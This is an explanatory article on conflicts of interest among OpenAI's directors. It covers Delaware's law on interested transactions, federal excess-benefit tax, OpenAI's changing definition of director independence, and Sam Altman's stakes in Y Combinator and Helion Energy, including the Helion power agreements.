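# Conflicts of interest among OpenAI directors

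## What counts as a conflict of interest on OpenAI's board

A charity controls OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. The charity's directors have a legal duty to serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. Several directors have also owned, run or financed companies that sell to OpenAI, buy from it or compete with it. Such ties can create a conflict of interest, a situation in which an outside interest could sway, or seem to sway, a decision a director makes for OpenAI.

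Having a conflict of interest is not an offence. Experienced directors often have other business interests, and boards sometimes recruit them because of those interests. The legal questions are whether the director tells colleagues about the interest, who then takes the decision, and whether the organisation gets fair terms.

### The charity and the business

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation under Delaware law. Its founding documents, attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's charity registry, irrevocably dedicate its property to charitable purposes and bar directors, officers and private persons from benefiting from its income or assets. This ban is best read as preventing the charity from giving its wealth away to insiders, while still allowing it to pay them a fair price. A literal reading would rule out paying directors anything,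 yet the bylaws in the same filing have sections on board compensation and on transactions in which a director has an interest.

The nonprofit has no stock and therefore no shareholders. Its 2015 certificate also rules out members, but its bylaws make the sitting directors the only members. Either way, nobody outside the board elects the directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote out a director whose side deals they distrust, but at this charity only the other directors or public officials can provide that check.

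In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how the nonprofit kept control of it. Investors and employees bought into a limited partnership and accepted a cap on their returns. The nonprofit owned the company that served as general partner, the party that legally controls a partnership and makes its decisions. The same company managed a second for-profit entity, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The nonprofit's board therefore had ultimate control of the whole structure, although Aprill and colleagues infer from the nonprofit's tax filings that it owned 50 percent or less of the partnership.

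OpenAI adopted its present structure on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders). When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special voting rights rather than its minority stake. It alone appoints every OpenAI Group director, and it can replace any of them at any time.

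OpenAI Group's board oversees the business, including its contracts for chips, power and data centres. The Foundation's board decides who sits on OpenAI Group's board, runs the charity's own programmes and, through its Safety and Security Committee, governs safety practices across both organisations. The California Attorney General's signed memorandum, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), records that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, says in its *November update* that OpenAI's original proposal would at best have had directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests. A supply contract would not normally fall under the safety rule.

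The two boards are mostly the same people, though. Under the 2025 plan, every Foundation director also joined OpenAI Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the Group board's meetings as a non-voting observer. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who head the financial companies Nubank and BNY, to both boards. In September it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board, with an observer's place on OpenAI Group's. So if an OpenAI Group director has a stake in a supplier, most of the Foundation directors who could object were also on the board that approved the deal.

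The table lists the directors whose outside interests are most relevant to this report. Sam Altman's service has a gap because the board dismissed him as chief executive and removed him as a director on 17 November 2023. He was reinstated as chief executive within days. A new board of Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers then took over (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when OpenAI also announced that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy.

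| Director | On the board | Main outside interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | By 2017 to November 2023; again since March 2024 | Personal investments in energy, chip and other companies; formerly the formal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund |
| Reid Hoffman | Until March 2023 | Co-founder of Inflection AI, a rival developer; partner at the investment firm Greylock |
| Adam D'Angelo | Since before November 2023 | Chief executive of Quora, whose product Poe gives access to chatbots, some of them built on OpenAI's models |
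| Bret Taylor, chair | Since November 2023 | Co-founder of Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Since January 2025 | Head of Global Infrastructure Partners, BlackRock's infrastructure investment business |

### Loyalty, and when a conflict is real

The duty of loyalty legally requires a director to put the organisation's interests ahead of personal ones. For a charity, those interests are its charitable purposes. Aprill and colleagues write that directors owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of those purposes. A rise in OpenAI Group's share price would not by itself excuse a Foundation director who steered business to her own company.

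A related-party transaction is a neutral term for a deal between an organisation and either one of its insiders or a company in which an insider has a substantial interest. Calling such a deal self-dealing accuses the insider of using their position in the organisation to benefit themselves.

Conflict-of-interest policies commonly distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts. A director who owns shares in a power company has an actual conflict if the board is deciding whether to buy electricity from that company. The conflict is potential if nobody has proposed a purchase but OpenAI will clearly need more electricity, and it becomes actual when the company makes an offer. If the director sold the shares last year but outsiders still believe she owns them, the conflict is apparent, because she gains nothing from the decision but people have some reason to doubt the decision.

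Delaware's statute on interested directors uses the term "material interest" instead of these labels. A material interest is a benefit that shareholders generally don't share and that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity on the particular deal. A purely apparent conflict falls outside that definition, which is one reason a board's own policy may need to be stricter than the law.

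### Four kinds of outside interest

The conflicts at OpenAI differ in what the director stands to gain and in how easy it is to tell when the director should step aside.

1. An interest in a company dealing with OpenAI. The director has a personal stake in the seller's side of a contract and a duty on the buyer's side, or the reverse. Altman's energy investments raise this problem.
2. Formal control of an affiliated entity. The director holds legal power over a fund or company connected with OpenAI, whether or not any profit comes with it. Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund was of this kind. Anyone who looks only for money will miss it.
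3. A role in a rival or a customer. Here there may be no contract to vote on. The trouble is that the director learns OpenAI's plans while running, or advising, a business that those plans affect. Hoffman, D'Angelo and Taylor have all held such roles.
4. Employment by a firm that finances the industry. Ogunlesi's firm invests in infrastructure, and OpenAI listed a seat on BlackRock's board among his directorships when it appointed him. Such a firm can gain from a boom in data centres without ever signing anything with OpenAI.

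Meyer (2023) reported in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* that US securities rules make listed companies disclose significant transactions with a director's other firm, but not the mere fact that the two firms compete. Delaware's statute similarly deals with an "act or transaction", so it fits a contract with a director's company well. A director who only sits on the board while building a competitor is subject to the general duty of loyalty, which sets a much less precise standard.

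### Delaware's rule for interested transactions

Section 144 of the Delaware Code's corporation law covers deals between a corporation, or its subsidiaries, and one of its directors. It also covers deals with any outside entity in which a director is an owner, partner, manager or officer, or has a financial interest. (Formal control is therefore enough to bring a deal within the section, even without a share of the profits.) A court may not block such a deal, or award damages against a director over it, on account of the conflict if the deal meets any one of three conditions:

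1. The board or one of its committees knows the material facts about the director's interest and about the deal, including any part the director played in negotiating it, and a majority of the disinterested directors approves it in good faith and without gross negligence.
2. A majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders approves it, and the vote is informed and uncoerced.
3. The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

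A director is disinterested if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it, and have no material relationship with anyone who does. If most of the board is not disinterested, the first condition requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

The section does not require recusal. A conflicted director may attend the meeting, count towards the quorum and vote, if enough disinterested directors approve. The first condition is about process, so a deal that satisfies it keeps its protection even if the price turns out to be poor, as long as the directors acted in good faith and without gross negligence.

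This protection used to be weaker. The old wording, struck through in Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), provided only that a contract was not void or voidable solely because of the conflict. According to Open Casebook, an online law textbook, meeting the conditions now also bars damages and other court remedies against the directors. The amendment took effect on 25 March 2025 and also applies to earlier deals. It does not apply to court proceedings already pending on or before 17 February 2025, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025).

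The rule applies differently to OpenAI's two corporations. Section 114 of the Delaware Code extends section 144 to nonprofits without stock but removes the stockholder vote, so the Foundation can rely only on approval by disinterested directors or on fairness. OpenAI Group has stockholders, so it can also use a stockholder vote. Because the Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's whole board, it appears to meet the statutory definition of a controlling stockholder. Deals between the Foundation and OpenAI Group would then come under a separate part of section 144, where board approval has to go through a committee with power to reject the deal. A contract between OpenAI Group and a director's private company would stay under the ordinary rule.

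Meeting one of the conditions does not prevent a court challenge on the ground that a deal breaks the corporation's certificate, its bylaws, or an agreement with a governmental authority. This exception matters for OpenAI because its 2025 memorandum with California is such an agreement. As the statute is worded, a vote of disinterested directors would not cure a breach of the memorandum.

### Federal tax law and California's oversight

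Section 4958 of the federal Internal Revenue Code is about price. It applies to charities exempt under section 501(c)(3), apart from private foundations, and it taxes an "excess benefit":

excess benefit = value the insider receives − value the charity receives in return

For this purpose, an insider is anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years. Voting directors count automatically, as do their close relatives and companies in which these people together hold more than 35 percent of the voting power. An insider who receives an excess benefit owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess, and a further 200 percent if they don't correct the transaction in time. Managers who knowingly approve the transaction can also owe a tax. The charity's terms are presumed reasonable if people without a conflict approve them, rely on comparable prices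 and record their reasons at the time.

OpenAI's nonprofit received its exemption letter in November 2016. Its present name includes the word "Foundation", but the tax returns that Aprill and colleagues cite are on Form 990, the form for public charities. (Private foundations use another form and face a near-total ban on deals with insiders.) Section 4958 therefore covers a deal between a director and the nonprofit itself. It is less clear whether the section covers a director's deals with OpenAI Group. Treasury regulations also count benefits provided through a company the charity controls, which for a stock corporation means owning more than half of the stock by vote or by value. The Foundation's 26 percent stake falls short by value, but it is debatable whether its exclusive right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors amounts to more than half by vote.

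California has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. The state requires charitable corporations that do business in California to register with the Attorney General and report their finances every year, wherever they incorporated. OpenAI registered in 2017. California also has a self-dealing statute, section 5233 of its Corporations Code, but it covers only nonprofit public benefit corporations formed under California law. Self-dealing at a Delaware nonprofit such as OpenAI falls under Delaware's section 144 instead. California's Attorney General can still investigate and sue over the use of charitable assets, which gives the office leverage. OpenAI completed its 2025 restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

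### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Boards usually handle conflicts of interest through disclosure, recusal or divestment. Disclosure means telling the other directors about the interest and everything material about the deal. Recusal means stepping out of a decision. It may cover only the vote, or also the discussion, the documents and the negotiations. Divestment means giving up the outside interest. A director who won't do that can resign from the board instead, as Hoffman did in March 2023.

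Douglas Chia, a corporate governance specialist at Rutgers Law School, told Meyer that boards usually begin with disclosure, let the director keep both roles, and ask for recusal when the conflict "really comes into play". Chia also gave the standard objection that a recused director still holds confidential information about both companies. Nell Minow of the advisory firm ValueEdge Advisors doubted that recusal could work for directors with competing AI ventures, because AI "issues concern every aspect of operations and strategy". David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, said that being strict has a drawback, because boards often invite these people specifically for their knowledge of the industry.

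Minow seems right about rivals, but the objection has much less force for a single supply contract, which is temporary and which other directors can judge without the conflicted one. A permanent conflict requires very wide recusal. Christiano, for example, also advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in that post he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all evaluations of AI models, presumably including competitors' models.

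A conflicted deal can be both lawful and fair. Suppose a Delaware charity with seven directors needs computer storage, and one director owns 40 percent of a storage company. She tells the board about her stake and that she suggested the company, then leaves the room. The other six directors, who have no ties to the company, compare its bid of $1 million a year with outside bids of $1.1 million and $1.2 million, accept it, and write down why. If the company makes a profit of $200,000 a year on the contract, her share is $80,000. She has an actual conflict and profits from the deal, but the charity pays $100,000 a year less than its next-best offer. The deal meets Delaware's first condition and very probably the fairness condition too, and it creates no excess benefit to tax.

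Suppose the six directors collect no outside bids and pay the conflicted director's company $1.5 million for storage that turns out to be worth $1.1 million. If they acted in good faith and were careless but not grossly negligent, Delaware law still protects them and her from damages over the conflict. Insiders can still owe federal tax on the $400,000 excess benefit, and her company counts as an insider because she owns more than 35 percent of it. The first tax is $100,000, and another $800,000 is due if nobody corrects the overpayment in time.

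If the price were still the original $1 million and she hid her stake, the charity would be no worse off financially. But the board's approval would no longer protect her, and if someone sued, she would have to show that the deal was fair.

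## Independence defined as owning no OpenAI equity

The storage example depended on six directors who had no ties to the seller. From 2019, OpenAI considered directors independent if they owned no equity in OpenAI. That test suited the problem OpenAI had in mind at the time, which was how to divide profits between investors and a charity, but it works poorly for a director who owns part of a supplier.

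### The 2019 rule

OpenAI (2019) set two limits on directors when it announced its for-profit partnership on 11 March 2019. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners (the investors and employees) might conflict with the mission, such as decisions about payouts to them.

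The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The no-equity rule makes good sense for votes on payouts, because a director with a stake who voted for a large payout would have been giving herself money that the partnership could otherwise have spent on the mission.

The board had eight members, so at most three could hold stakes. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were employees. The other five were D'Angelo, Hoffman, Holden Karnofsky, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis. (TechCrunch listed Sue Yoon instead of Zilis, which doesn't change the count.) Hoffman was a borderline case because his charitable foundation had invested in the partnership. If all three employees held stakes and the foundation's investment counted as his, four directors would have had stakes, one more than the rule allowed. OpenAI did not explain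 in its announcement how the rule treated a stake held through a charity.

The rule restricted voting, so a director with a stake could apparently still join the discussion. It also applied only to decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. If OpenAI overpays a director's power company, less money is left for both the investors and the mission. Because the two don't conflict in this case, the rule does not stop that director from voting.

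### The argument for the test

OpenAI announced the rule without defending it at length, but the reasoning seems to be this:

1. A director who holds no equity in OpenAI gains nothing when OpenAI's profits rise.
2. A director who gains nothing from OpenAI's profits has no financial reason to put profit ahead of the mission.
3. A director with no financial reason to favour profit will judge impartially what the mission requires.

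The second premise is hard to dispute, but the first is true only if owning shares is the only way a director can profit from OpenAI. Someone who owns a company that sells to OpenAI gets more orders as OpenAI grows. A customer can gain from low prices, and an investor in a fund can gain if the fund owns part of OpenAI.

The third premise covers only financial motives. Altman told a conference in June 2023 that he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from running OpenAI, including impact and an interesting life (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*). Paul Graham, Altman's mentor and a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, had offered two explanations that March: Altman probably had enough money already, and "he likes power". When Vanity Fair asked Altman in September 2026 whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer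 to true" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second to its mission*). A chief executive who wants power, or just wants to keep the job, has a reason to favour growth that will not show up in a list of shareholders.

### How OpenAI's description of independence changed

OpenAI used the equity test again on the day the board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) wrote that most of its directors were independent and that "the independent directors do not hold equity in OpenAI". The quoted statement could be a definition of independence or an extra fact about people who were independent for other reasons. OpenAI named D'Angelo, McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner as independent, and listed the fourth director, Sutskever, separately as chief scientist.

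Before the dismissal, the board had six directors, including Altman and Brockman, so three independent directors would not have been a majority. If the earlier board had an independent majority, it must have counted Altman, its chief executive, as independent. This fits Robison's June 2023 account that Altman had initially chosen to hold no stake so that most of the board would remain independent of the company.

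That would be strange at an ordinary listed company, because US stock exchanges do not let a company count its own executives as independent. The difference could soon matter in practice, because OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

Not For Private Gain compared the successive restructuring plans and found that OpenAI's original proposal dropped the commitment to an independent majority, while the final terms of October 2025 restored it. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned over the restructuring, read out the new definition of independence in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers. They must also have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment", and OpenAI Group's board decides whether they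 meet that condition.

This definition is better because it excludes Altman whatever he owns, and it can cover a stake in a supplier or a job at a rival, but it relies on the directors to assess one another. OpenAI's structure page describes Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent despite their outside businesses. Either the board has concluded that those businesses could not compromise their judgment, or it expects disclosure and recusal to deal with any conflicts. Whitmer thought the attorneys general had probably taken the second view, which is the traditional one, but that disclosure and recusal were probably not enough for a company like OpenAI. He also pointed out that the public doesn't know which directors, if any, recused themselves from decisions about the restructuring.

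Moving away from the equity test also has a drawback, since whether a director owns equity was at least an easy question to answer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and for the last two of those years the partnership could give its staff equity-like stakes. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment mentions his old job, but not whether he holds any OpenAI stock. Under the 2019 rule, his holdings would have determined whether he could vote on payouts.

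### Altman's indirect stake

Altman testified about AI regulation before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. When Senator John Kennedy asked how much he made at OpenAI, Altman said he earned enough for health insurance, according to Fox News. He added, "I have no equity in OpenAI" (quoted in Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024, *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*).

This was accurate as a statement about shares in his own name. A company spokesperson later told Fortune (2024) that Altman also held no profit-participation units, the equity-like pay some employees received. In early 2026 his salary was about $76,000, while OpenAI's employees averaged $1.5 million in stock-based pay (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*).

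But Altman, who had run Y Combinator until 2019, still had an interest in it, and Y Combinator had invested in OpenAI. He acknowledged this publicly a month after the hearing. Robison reported that Altman called his possible gain "immaterial" and said he had wondered about taking a single share "so I never have to answer this question again".

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, was another of the witnesses in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. In December 2023 Marcus wrote that Altman's statement was "only half the truth" and that he should have disclosed the indirect stake, which Marcus guessed might be worth tens of millions of dollars. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger who quoted that criticism, tried to find out how much of OpenAI Y Combinator owned. One unnamed source told him about 0.6 percent. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that would be worth:

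0.006 × $852 billion ≈ $5.1 billion

Gruber gives no figure for Altman's share of Y Combinator's holding. Each 1 percent of that holding would be worth about $51 million, so Altman's interest could be a tiny fraction of OpenAI and still be worth a lot of money.

The matter came up again in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. On 12 May 2026 Altman confirmed in testimony that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the Senate. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

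The Senate answer seems literally true but incomplete. Kennedy had asked what Altman made from OpenAI, and a full answer would include even a small indirect stake. But the Y Combinator stake is probably the less important omission. Molo also showed the court a document listing Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, worth over $2 billion in total, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt with OpenAI* (2026). None of those holdings is equity in OpenAI, so a director could own all of them and still count as independent under this definition.

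### Would equity have been better?

Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by $100 million, all of which ends up as profit for the supplier. A director who owns 10 percent of the supplier and none of OpenAI gains $10 million and loses nothing. If he also owned 7 percent of OpenAI, the overpayment would cost him $7 million as a shareholder, and his net gain would fall to $3 million. Ignoring taxes,

net gain = (share of supplier − share of OpenAI) × overpayment

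Owning no OpenAI equity makes a director's conflict somewhat worse when OpenAI contracts with a company he partly owns. If OpenAI overpays that company, a director with no OpenAI equity gains however small his share of the supplier, while a director with 7 percent of OpenAI gains only if he owns more than 7 percent of the supplier. The same arithmetic applies when OpenAI undercharges a director's company.

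Investors want a chief executive to have "skin in the game", meaning that he gets richer or poorer along with them. Andy Harrison, who heads the venture capital firm S32, told Goldman and colleagues that investors would typically be concerned about a chief executive without an "aligned interest". According to reports in September 2024, OpenAI was considering giving Altman a 7 percent stake, worth about $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. The size of the stake was ordinary by startup standards. Jody Thelander, a pay consultant, put the median at around 6.5 percent for male founders who had raised more than $90 million.

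According to Fortune (2024), Altman and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff at a meeting that investors were concerned about Altman's lack of a stake in the company. Altman denied that a huge equity grant was coming. Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed giving Altman equity but said it had not discussed specific numbers or made a decision.

The problem with the investors' argument is that equity aligns a chief executive with shareholders, while OpenAI's directors are supposed to serve its mission. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 7% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $60 billion. A chief executive with that stake would watch the price of electricity carefully, but would also have a great deal to lose from delaying a profitable model that might be unsafe. Tracy Barba, who works on venture ethics at Santa Clara University, raised the concern with Goldman and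 colleagues that investors and company leaders may begin to put financial returns ahead of the long-term consequences for society.

The 2025 restructuring weakens the objection slightly, because the Foundation now owns the same ordinary stock as other shareholders and a higher share price gives the charity more to spend. But the objection still holds when the profitable choice is the dangerous one, which is the case OpenAI's founders worried about most. Equity would have made Altman a worse judge of safety delays, even though it would have made him a better judge of supply contracts.

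He still had no direct equity in the autumn of 2026. Dina reported that in the Vanity Fair interview, published on 5 October, he described his Y Combinator interest as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". He also said that turning down equity had been a mistake, and that not having it was a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people don't think that way about money.

### Brockman's and Sutskever's holdings

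Two of Altman's former colleagues on the board did take equity. Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5 percent of the company at its latest valuation. He had invested none of his own money, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI president discloses his $30b stake in the company* (2026), an Associated Press report. A week later Sutskever put his stake at roughly $7 billion, or 0.8 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

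The 2019 rule was designed for directors like these. It let a minority of directors hold stakes but barred them from voting on payouts. But a stake does not determine how a director will behave. Although Sutskever presumably already had equity that a crisis at the company could have made much less valuable, he helped remove Altman in November 2023.

Brockman's other financial ties are harder to fit into the rule. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of Altman's family office, the firm that manages his private wealth. The share was worth $10 million at the time, according to *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, heard about the share from Altman and emailed Musk that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side". Birchall thought Brockman would have "a greater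 allegiance to Sam as a result". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Brockman on whether he was loyal to Altman, and Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit in 2017 and had no shares to offer, so Altman may simply have been topping up Brockman's pay at his own expense. Altman testified that he had donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit and given early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. Brockman's share may have been among those interests. Musk's side alleges instead that financial incentives led Brockman to support Altman in turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

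Whatever Altman intended, a director who has received $10 million from another director is badly placed to supervise him. The gift also gave Brockman an interest in Altman's private investments. If the family office owns part of a company that sells to OpenAI, Brockman gains from the sale along with Altman. Brockman testified that he also had direct holdings of this sort: a stake in the fusion company Helion, and shares in the chip company Cerebras that he owned at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company.

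Delaware's test of material relationships can catch such ties, but OpenAI's equity test covers only stakes in OpenAI. Brockman's own stake in OpenAI would have kept him out of a vote on payouts, but the 2019 rule would have let him vote on a contract with one of Altman's companies. He is no longer a director and can't vote, but as president he may still influence which deals reach the board and what the directors hear about them. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited his share of the family fund when it asked Altman for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies for both officers and directors.

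## Altman's energy investments and the Helion agreements

Altman's stake in Helion Energy was by far the largest of the nine holdings that Molo showed the court. Helion, based in Everett, Washington, is trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. Altman owns roughly a third of the company and chaired its board for more than ten years. OpenAI has made two agreements about buying Helion's electricity. Altman therefore has a large financial interest in the seller while owing a duty of loyalty to OpenAI, the buyer. Until March 2026, he also owed a duty to Helion as its chairman.

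### How Altman came to own a third of Helion

Four founders started Helion in 2013. Altman testified that he was friends with them and first invested in 2015, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), though some press accounts say 2014. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reports that he also became chairman in 2015, shortly after recruiting Helion into Y Combinator's programme for young companies. OpenAI began in December of that year, so Altman has had a role in both organisations throughout OpenAI's existence.

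In 2021 Altman put $375 million of his own money into Helion's $500 million financing round. Helion announced a further $1.7 billion of commitments alongside that round, tied to specific milestones. Altman's shares are now worth several times what he paid in that round, but reports over the years have given $375 million as the size of his stake, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* noted.

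Helion's first customer was Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. In May 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first power plant, which Helion plans to start up in 2028. The contract gives Helion another year to reach at least 50 megawatts. Fortune (2023) reported that most experts thought commercial fusion was decades away, and that Robert Rosner, a physicist at the University of Chicago, called the contract "the most audacious thing I've ever heard". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company would not have signed if it were not optimistic about the engineering.

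Altman ran OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft's money, while he chaired Helion, which wanted Microsoft as a customer. He was not buying anything for OpenAI in the Microsoft-Helion deal, so this was not an ordinary conflict between buyer and seller. Mark Molumphy, a corporate governance lawyer, told the energy news site Latitude Media in November 2023 that Altman's overlapping roles raised a "host of possible issues". He added that such overlaps were "a very big problem in Silicon Valley" and not unique to Altman.

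### The approach to OpenAI's board and the 2024 agreement

By then, Altman had suggested that OpenAI become a customer too. According to Reuters, he testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. His request made the conflict of interest an actual one, because the board now had a decision to make about a company he chaired and partly owned.

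Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had considered a large energy supply agreement with Helion, according to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site. Helion had not yet shown that it could produce fusion power at scale, and Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in it. Those interests were disclosed to the board, and neither man voted on the deal. Even so, the proposal gave Zilis a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. She thought it an outlier among the deals the board had considered, "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology".

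Zilis cited this as one of several incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour, although by her own account the directors knew about the interests. Her testimony is decent evidence that one director thought the deal unwise, but not that anyone hid anything. Zilis has also worked for Musk and has four children with him, so her criticisms of Altman should be treated with some caution. That connection also makes the parts of her testimony that help Altman more believable, because she had little reason to invent them.

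Zilis left the board in 2023, before Helion signed its first agreement with OpenAI in 2024. The vote she described can't have been on the final document, unless the companies waited months to sign what the board had already approved. The old board may have approved the idea in principle. Or the first proposal may have lapsed and the board that took over after Altman's dismissal may have approved a new one, in which case Zilis's testimony does not cover the decision that led to the 2024 agreement. Altman's approach in late 2022 is consistent with either explanation.

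Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign the agreement. By recusal he meant withdrawing from the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms, so the term did not cover his earlier advocacy. Under Delaware's rule, the deal can still have legal protection despite that advocacy if the directors who approved it knew he had advocated for it. A board that first heard of the idea from Altman would almost certainly have known that he favoured it.

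But recusal "on both sides" has a practical weakness, because OpenAI's negotiators worked for Altman and Helion's worked for a company he chaired. Both teams knew he wanted the deal to happen. Recusal stopped him from dictating a price, but it didn't give OpenAI's staff a reason to bargain hard against their chief executive's company.

Altman told the court that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion. He said the 2024 agreement gave OpenAI "the opportunity to do that in the future", which sounds more like an option or a framework than a purchase. The Mendocino Voice reported that he told Molo more generally that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions as appropriate.

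On 28 January 2025 Helion announced that it had raised another $425 million, at a valuation of $5.425 billion including the new money. Helion (2025) listed Altman among the existing investors who took part, and a fund run by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank among the new ones. In March 2026 a spokesperson still mentioned only Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor as announced customers, so Helion apparently had not announced its OpenAI agreement as a customer deal. But new investors usually see a company's important contracts before they invest, so the agreement may have influenced the valuation even though the public didn't know about it.

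### The proposed investment and the second agreement

The next proposal would have made OpenAI a part-owner of Helion. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee quoted a Wall Street Journal article of 16 April, which reported that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in the company. The investment would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. The committee gave no date for the proposal, but it must have come after the January 2025 financing, from which the sixfold increase is measured, and before the article appeared.

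The Journal also reported that the proposal unnerved some OpenAI employees, who stayed out of an internal chat channel for discussing it because they worried that their comments might end up in court. If that is right, the process was defective, because directors who review an investment rely on staff to tell them whether the price makes sense.

OpenAI turned the investment down but obtained rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of the Journal's reporting. According to the same summary, Helion has used those rights to attract other investors. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the sworn testimony. The refusal counts in OpenAI's favour because it shows that somebody there could say no to Altman about a company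 in which he had more than a billion dollars.

Altman announced on 23 March 2026 that he had left Helion's board. He said the two roles had become untenable as the companies began to explore working together "at significant scale" (Lamba, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*). He kept his shares. *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* (Outlook Business, 2026) quotes a post on X in which he wrote that he would stay out of negotiations because of his financial interest, but that "from a governance perspective this will make things easier for both companies".

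A person who sits on two companies' boards owes loyalty to both, and he can't get the best price for each when they negotiate with each other. Resigning from one board solves that problem but leaves his financial interest in place, so Delaware's rule on interested transactions still applies.

On the same day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the terms under discussion, citing one unnamed source. OpenAI would be guaranteed a share of Helion's production, initially 12.5 percent. The talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large conventional nuclear reactor.) The framework was basic, and many conditions remained to be met, including the choice of a site.

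Altman testified in May that he knew of a second agreement made in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details. The 50 gigawatts in the Journal's account match the terms Axios reported, so this is probably the deal Axios described. If so, and if the companies were still talking on 23 March, as Axios reported, they reached the agreement in the last days of the month. Helion's spokesperson nevertheless told GeekWire in May that Altman had recused himself from "a potential deal" with OpenAI, and that he had left the board so that the companies could explore future partnerships. Altman's and the spokesperson's accounts could both be accurate if the March agreement gave OpenAI rights to future power without committing it to buy any.

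### What a $35 billion valuation would have been worth to Altman

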